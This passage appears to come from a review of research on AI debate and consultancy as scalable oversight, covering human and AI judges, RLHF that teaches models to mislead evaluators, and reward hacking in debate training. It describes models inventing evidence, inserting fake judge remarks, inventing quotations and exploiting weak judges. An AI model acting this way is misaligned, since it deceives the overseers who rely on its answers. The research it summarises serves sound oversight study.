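In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts after debates concerned the same function, which appears to convert a number to another base. The number 8 in base 3 is 22, which was one of the two options, but the code subtracts where a real conversion would divide, so it gives 222. To get the right answer, someone has to follow the code line by line rather than rely on its apparent purpose. A non-programmer would need an opponent to point out the fault, and in both debates the opponent failed to explain it clearly enough to convince the judge.

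The researchers think the test failed because the models were too bad at defending wrong answers, so they do not count the pilots as evidence against debate. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", and a consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contains one. It told the judge that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical way. In the second pilot, a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5, which a judge could reject without knowing how to program.

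Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. Harder questions reduced this problem, but also led the honest debaters to make more mistakes. Some judges worked around the skill gap on their own. One wrote that they had worked through the computation step by step and reached one of the two outputs.

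The researchers wanted to study a gap that an AI could exploit, and had planned to use consultancy to check that their experiment contained one. If a consultant with the wrong answer cannot fool the judge, the gap is too small to matter, whatever happens in the debates. 19 of 20 consultancies ended in the right verdict, so the researchers concluded that the setting did not represent the problem and dropped the project in that form.

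That is a fair reason to distrust these pilots, but as a general rule it would tend to make debate look better than consultancy, because researchers who keep only the tasks on which consultants fool people will tend to keep those on which consultancy does badly. The pilots also showed that people make little use of a tool they do not understand. Judges averaged between about one and two searches per session, and some searched for a variable name that the programmer had made up.

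The models in these pilots are more than two years old. Newer models are much better at defending a false position, but the non-programmer's question is still unanswered.

### Claims that people already have views about

People have views about health that they don't have about the output of an unfamiliar function, and those views may decide which debater they believe. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and recruited 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. In the 2025 preprint, people judged only claims about COVID-19, while AI judges assessed the claims about climate change.

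Each judge first said whether a claim was true, such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viral particles. The judge then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had scientific sources to cite. Judges could question either debater. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

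| Judges' prior views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made judges with mainstream views less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, so debate led consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by 5 among sceptical ones. The five-point lead could be chance (*p* = 0.2). The difference between the two leads could also be chance, according to a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person (*p* = 0.13). It is therefore too early to conclude that debate suits people with mainstream views better.

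In the preprint's consultancy sessions, people ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 0.21. Recchia's participants, who questioned an older model about other subjects, were similarly bad at telling when it was wrong.

Judges with mainstream views were more likely than sceptical judges to give up a right answer. When judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their minds in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptical judges in 25 of 64. Perhaps people who doubt official health advice also doubted the AI. Across both groups, judges changed their minds in about half of these sessions, although Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement often provokes resistance.

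Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Across both groups, judges' confidence also matched the facts better with debate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than judges did with consultancy.

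This study does not separate the effect of the debaters' reasoning from the effect of supplying missing facts any better than the studies with stories did. The debaters had scientific sources and the judges did not, and the most common tactic, according to AI raters, was to bring up conflicting evidence. The judges may simply have learned about trials they had never heard of.

### Unfamiliar science

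*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports the newest experiment with people. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion in the laboratory and computers that do a billion billion calculations a second. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and nobody had a hidden text to quote from.

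Each participant judged one topic. On supersonic aircraft, they first said whether anyone had built a reliable one. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it had paid for exploratory research and given up. After that, they either read a debate with three short turns for each side or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

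The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

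Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate (*p* = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests) but hardly changed after consultancy. Even so, people became more confident with a consultant than with a debate.

A significant change in accuracy in only one group does not establish that debate beats consultancy. The debate group finished 8.9 percentage points ahead, but that difference is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.25 in a simple test on the numbers of people, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 points). The changes in accuracy differ more clearly, by nearly 19 points (*p* ≈ 0.03 in a rough calculation), but more than half of that is because the debate group started ten points lower.

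The debate group's low starting accuracy may explain some of its improvement. The group began at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If people who didn't know the answer had guessed again after reading, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any help from the debate. The final 57.6% is also not significantly above 50%.

People in the debate group changed their answer more often when it was wrong (35%) than when it was right (11%). If they had only been guessing again, the two rates should have been about equal, as they were in the consultancy group (41% and 44%). Another 232 people in the same project read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, and since 51% is not unusually low, the gain was not a recovery from a bad start.

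In total, 324 people read a debate and then answered the question it was about, and 190 of them (58.6%) answered correctly. So the finding that people improve after reading a debate is fairly secure. It is still uncertain whether they end up more accurate than people with a consultant (*p* ≈ 0.11), mainly because only 80 people had a consultant.

Prior belief mattered here too. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who began with the correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the false one. The second group improved more but still scored below chance. Neither change was significant on its own.

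The experiment required the debater with the wrong statement to defend the false general belief as well, which made lying harder than it might be in real life. In the supersonic example, that debater had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, while its opponent described Concorde carrying passengers. Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did about it. In the experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues, much of the benefit to the judge also came from making the liar commit to a position.

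The consultants had to follow the same rule, but their judges had no opponent to bring up Concorde. Even so, more than four in ten people chose the wrong statement after a debate. They could not check whether Concorde had flown, so they compared the two accounts using only their own knowledge. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them, so a few of the answers may be disputed.

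### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

All these experiments except Parrish's compare debate with a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary chatbot argues for its own answer, and a good one is usually right. A sceptic can therefore object that debate has outperformed a consultant nobody would choose to use.

Rahman's figures show how much depends on the consultant's accuracy. Suppose that accuracy changes, but people still agree with the consultant 84% of the time when it is right and 63% of the time when it is wrong, and still score 70% with debates.

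| How often the consultant is right | Judge questions the consultant | Judge accepts every answer | Judge watches a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate does best in the first row, which is the case the experiment tested. If the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, debate is the worst of the three, and the best policy is to accept every answer. The exact figures could change, because real judges might trust a better AI more, and a better AI might also argue the honest side better.

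Khan's experiment raises a similar doubt, because people would probably have done a little better by asking an AI that could read the stories and taking its word. That AI judge picked the right answer 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people who judged debates.

Defenders of the comparison reply that this assumes an AI that tries to give the right answer, while scalable oversight is meant for systems that may not. If a capable system has learned to mislead, nobody can look up its rate of deception, and its record on questions that people can check may not show how often it misleads on other questions. On this view, an assigned wrong answer stands in for that case, and the even split is not a prediction of how often AI will deceive. The NYU team likewise used consultancy to find out whether an AI could fool the judge at all.

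This is a good reason to test judges against a dishonest consultant, but not to report a single average for honest and dishonest ones. *When does debate help a weak judge*, which reports experiments with AI judges, notes that a one-sided consultant can make judges more inclined to agree, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether they err by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. In about 80% of the mistakes in Rahman's consultancies, the judge agreed with a wrong consultant. When researchers publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, as Rahman and colleagues' data allow, readers can work out the accuracy for an AI they trust and for one they do not.

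Another remedy is to let the AI choose which side to argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this with AI judges, which accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after an open consultancy, where a single AI argues for the answer it chose. Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment that had shown the same result with human judges and a leading model.

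The comparison between debate and consultancy has another weakness, even if AI is dishonest. A debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer, but half of all consultancies do not. Part of debate's lead may therefore come from judges hearing both cases, and the attacks and replies may add little. Researchers could test this by asking one AI to write the best case for each answer and letting people compare the two without attacks or replies.

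Parrish's first experiment came close to this design and found no benefit, but people, not an AI, wrote the arguments. In Recchia's study, people who read a case for both answers before they questioned the AI did not improve significantly more than the other participants. If two prepared cases worked as well as a debate, a tenant could get the same help from one chatbot with one extra request. But the tenant would be relying on that chatbot to argue honestly against its own answer.

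## What happens when AI is optimised to win the judge's approval

Whether a chatbot argues honestly against its own answer depends partly on what its developer rewarded in training. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so it may make a system better at producing errors that raters miss. Most of the experiments described so far cannot reveal this effect, because they used AI systems that had not been trained to win the judges' approval.

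### Why a good judge can become a bad one

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is better than most of the lay judges in these experiments managed. Now suppose an AI drafts several versions of each answer and shows the judge one that will win acceptance, if any of them would. If the judge's reaction to each version is independent, a wrong answer with *n* versions gets past the judge with probability

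1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Versions to choose from | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 0.34 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

The judge is equally careful in every row, but in the last row acceptance is almost no evidence that an answer is right. Training can have a similar effect without showing the judge any extra versions, because it reinforces whatever traits won approval in thousands of earlier answers. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning more reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

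The example is pessimistic because different versions of a wrong answer often share a flaw, and a judge who catches it in one will probably catch it in the others. Training can also raise approval by making more answers correct. Whether it does depends largely on whether the system can improve its accuracy more easily than its presentation. On questions that are too hard for the system, training can improve only the presentation.

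*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection on ten programming problems. As the number of attempts to choose from rose from one to 20, the chosen programs convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic before the verdict removed the effect, though ten problems are too few to show how general this is.

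### The first direct test on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long story was right. They could consult the story but did not have time to read it properly. For programming problems, ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

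Having people mark every output during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human judges. For the story questions, they tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

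| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

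Carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes either. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more mistakes on these programs, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. This is a problem for lay judges, because contradictions had exposed many of the wrong guesses in Recchia's experiment.

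The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and evaluators could see from its clear layout that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests the evaluators wrote. The maker of the school-trips app depends on the same kind of check, because she can judge her program only by running it.

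Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness, measured by the full tests or the known answers. On 160 sampled questions per task, correctness improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less. The story model's explanations became unconvincing, because training did not reward them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

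### Doubts about the story questions

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the stories off very early. When they asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, the answer was no for 86% to 88% of them. The reward models received none of the story. In most cases, the model being trained could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so learning to sound convincing was almost the only way to get more reward.

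They repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then used a newer model, supplied the full stories and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy originally fell. They nevertheless write that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing information.

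They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They say in another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

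In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that a reward model without access to the story represents people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is partly persuasive, but even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which this reward model could not do. The original paper also presented the set-up as ordinary training and, according to the critique, did not mention these restrictions.

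The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands. But for the story questions, it comes from a model that had little chance of learning the truth, so it is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It may be better evidence about questions that are too hard for the AI, where it is also easier to make wrong answers more convincing than to make them right. The critique affects the programming result less, but that result comes from ten students and one small, old model.

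### Biased presentation in a debate

An opposing debater might protect the judge by pointing out misleading arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story with a known solution. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, either the correct or the incorrect side presented its case in a way meant to exploit a common bias in human judgment.

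Biased presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimated effects for the four kinds of bias studied ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers had also selected the debates in advance, keeping a biased version only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. A typical attempt might therefore sway people less than these did. But training on human verdicts would also select whatever worked, based on people's reactions instead of those of AI judges.

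Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The stories themselves may explain some of this gap, because there were only four and the same side always spoke first in each. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two of the four, so overall accuracy was roughly 52%, about the same as guessing.

Recognising the bias may help. The 88 people who correctly identified the biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

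The study shows that these methods can work on people even when an opponent can reply. It doesn't show that debate training would produce them, because the researchers told the AI debaters to use them.

### What persuasion experiments show about judging facts

Language models can be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

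In another of their experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

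These results do not measure how well people judge facts. A policy proposal has no correct answer, so changing one's mind about it is not a mistake, and a persuasive conversation may leave someone better informed. The participants also heard only one side. They earned nothing for catching a false claim, so they had less reason to check than a tenant who needs to know whether a lease clause is enforceable.

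People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes in opinion. If these results hold more widely, developers who reward an AI for persuasion do little to encourage accuracy.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later decline does little to help someone who has to accept or reject an answer as soon as they have read it.

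### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can also reward answers for being easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this with school-level mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

The prover had two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, and with a wrong solution in the sneaky role. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions, then retrained the prover against the improved verifier. The sneaky solutions were meant to expose weaknesses that the next version of the verifier could learn to avoid.

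The aim is for the judge to accept more right answers while accepting few wrong ones, even when an AI is trying to get wrong answers accepted. Ordinary approval training rewards the AI whenever the judge accepts an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Over successive rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used only an AI verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose flaws grew subtler. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at fooling people, and users benefit only if the developer releases just the helpful version.

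A model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one also trained to be clear, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for clarity a "legibility tax". Their experiment also provides little evidence about people who lack the skill to check an answer, because most adults could check school-level mathematics given enough time. And the training needs known answers, which are often missing for the questions where people most need help.

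### Training against an opponent

Debate training does not need known answers, because the judge's verdict determines the debaters' reward. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains the hope that a strong opponent will provide some defence against a system that learns to exploit a fixed grader.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, to persuade the judge brought no such gain. This fits Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters helped AI judges while more persuasive consultants misled them.

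The newest experiments use harder reasoning problems and a judge weaker than the system being trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Google model as the judge. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an AI supplying the verdicts. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

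In one version of the training, the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the debate version, it also saw a short criticism. The same model wrote the solution and the criticism, and the critic's reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

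With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training on the known answers. Accuracy with the critic then held steady. This stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so cannot know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit judges unless developers restrict them in some way.

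They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the judge's verdicts and the accuracy of the solutions, but the solver's replies became more aggressive.

In work from 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weak AI judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The two teams used different models, and the model in Wells's experiment could already solve most of the problems. This may be one reason Kenton's results look better.

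It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to human judges. A person would probably notice a fake verdict in a solution, but a long list of objections might still sway them. The judge in Kenton's experiment also stayed the same throughout, whereas people can learn to recognise a trick, or get tired and stop looking for it.

A smaller test in the same project suggests that even honest critics would have trouble convincing a weak judge. A model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers used the known answers to reward it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weak judge of the correct verdict. A critic that found a real security hole in the school-trips app could have the same difficulty convincing the app's maker.

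## Whether panels or AI judges do better than one person

If the app's maker cannot tell whether a critic is right, she could ask two friends and go with the majority, or let another AI decide. Developers have the same options when one rater's judgments are too poor to train a model on.

### When a vote beats one judge

Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of seven such people would be right 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. It also implies that a majority does worse than one person when each person is right less than half the time. For example, if each is right 40% of the time,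 a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

People's mistakes are rarely independent, because some questions mislead almost everyone. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of three people would be right 97% of the time on the first half and 22% on the second. That averages 59%, slightly worse than one person alone.

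The voting rule also matters when a panel has to accept or reject an AI's answer. The table assumes three independent judges who each accept 82% of right answers and 62.5% of wrong ones, as people did after questioning a chatbot in Recchia's experiment.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Deference wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 82% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Majority of three | 91% | 68% | 79% |
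| Accept only if all three accept | 55% | 24% | 63% |
| Accept unless all three reject | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A majority of three judges accepts even more wrong answers than one judge does, because each judge was more likely than not to accept them. Majority voting still helps overall, because it rejects only half as many right answers. If the AI is reliable, the judges would do best to overrule it only when all three object, which would catch just 5% of its errors but reject fewer than 1% of its right answers. Someone deciding whether to put pupils' medical records online might prefer to accept only answers that all three judges accept.

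### Panels of people

The best evidence on human panels comes from the debates about unfamiliar science in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers took existing judgments from 216 people who had each judged a debate alone, sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. They also tried giving more weight to the votes of more confident people.

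| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both improvements are statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but they measure the effect of the debate, not of voting. Across the project, 58.6% of people who read a debate answered correctly afterwards. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the groups' accuracy. Voting therefore seems to have added about four percentage points. With only 72 groups, the true accuracy of the majority vote could be anywhere from about 51% to 73%.

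Voting also makes the improvement look larger than it was for individuals. The groups improved by 19 points, while their members improved by 13. Slightly fewer than half of the people were right before the debate and more than half were right after it, and majority voting moves both figures further from 50%.

A panel can help correct one person's mistake, but not a misconception that most of its members share. Of the 36 groups in which most members began with the correct general belief about the topic, 30 voted for the right answer after the debate. Of the 36 in which most members began with the false belief, only 15 (42%) did, which is no better than the 44% accuracy of individuals with the false belief in the main debate group.

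Weighting votes by confidence changed the result for only two groups, so its advantage could be luck. It is reasonable after a debate, because people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. It could do harm after a consultancy, because people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Seven switched from a right answer to a wrong one and six did the reverse, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Three more people were right afterwards than before, which could easily be due to chance.

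### AI judges that may already know the answer

Human panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers want a weaker AI to do the judging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an early large test, found that when nothing was hidden from the AI judge, debate helped it little, and could lower its accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

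Newer AI judges have also given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, several AI models judged the same debates as the human participants.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
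| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma, a very small model, got worse, but no other model's change was statistically significant. The five larger models still ended far ahead of people, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. Their high scores are therefore little evidence of how well they assess arguments, which an AI judge would have to do when it does not know the answer.

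The researchers also told the AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. With these instructions, all five larger models were right about 50% of the time before the debates. Debate raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the others. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false belief, it was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards.

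Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They gave AI judges personas with the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

The two studies differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' own knowledge and in what the debates involved, and these differences could explain the contrast. Judges in the later study were told to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Some models may have given the first instruction more weight. The debaters in the COVID-19 study had scientific sources to cite, while in the later study one side had to defend a false general belief as well as a false statement.

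The 78.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI judges generally do better than people. Without personas, AI judges did no better than people in one study and much better in the other. In both studies, the models may have been able to answer the questions on their own.

### Panels of AI judges

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so having them vote helps little. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mix of true and false beliefs, rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Using seven copies instead of three did not reliably help. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

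The copies seem to have followed the majority. When three of them talked without having to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When they had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time.

Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion among seven judges from five models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

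### When an AI judge can use criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when a critic helps an AI judge. One model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so it lacked skill rather than information. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

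The score, called macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores below 50 out of 100. The researchers also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
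|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. In these pairs, the critic was better at classifying answers than the unaided judge, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

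Simpler instructions to the judge halved the gain in the first pair, to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the method could use far fewer resources. Where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic, so accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as having a judge. The judge's checking would matter more with a critic that invents faults, as critics trained to win have done, but these critics had no such training.

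### When two AI advisers settle their disagreement

A weak judge might need less skill if the AI systems resolved their dispute before reporting to it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on difficult exam questions where two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. For up to five turns, the advisers looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker AI then gave the final answer.

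| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A standard debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| A discussion to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |
| For comparison, the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Resolving the disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 tests. But exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start, so picking one by coin toss would have scored 50%, and the debates did no better than that. On average, always following the stronger adviser would have beaten every method in the table, although someone would need both advisers' track records to know which one to follow.

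The average combines different results for the two pairs of advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the discussion led to 67.6% accuracy, slightly better than Kimi's 64.9% alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it led to 56.5%, lower than Claude's 64.4% alone.

The judge made little difference. The advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have been answers that both advisers supported. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and warn that false agreement could encourage overreliance. A tenant who saw two chatbots disagree and then settle on one answer would probably be reassured, but in this experiment the agreed answer was often wrong.

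### When a detailed account makes an AI judge too suspicious

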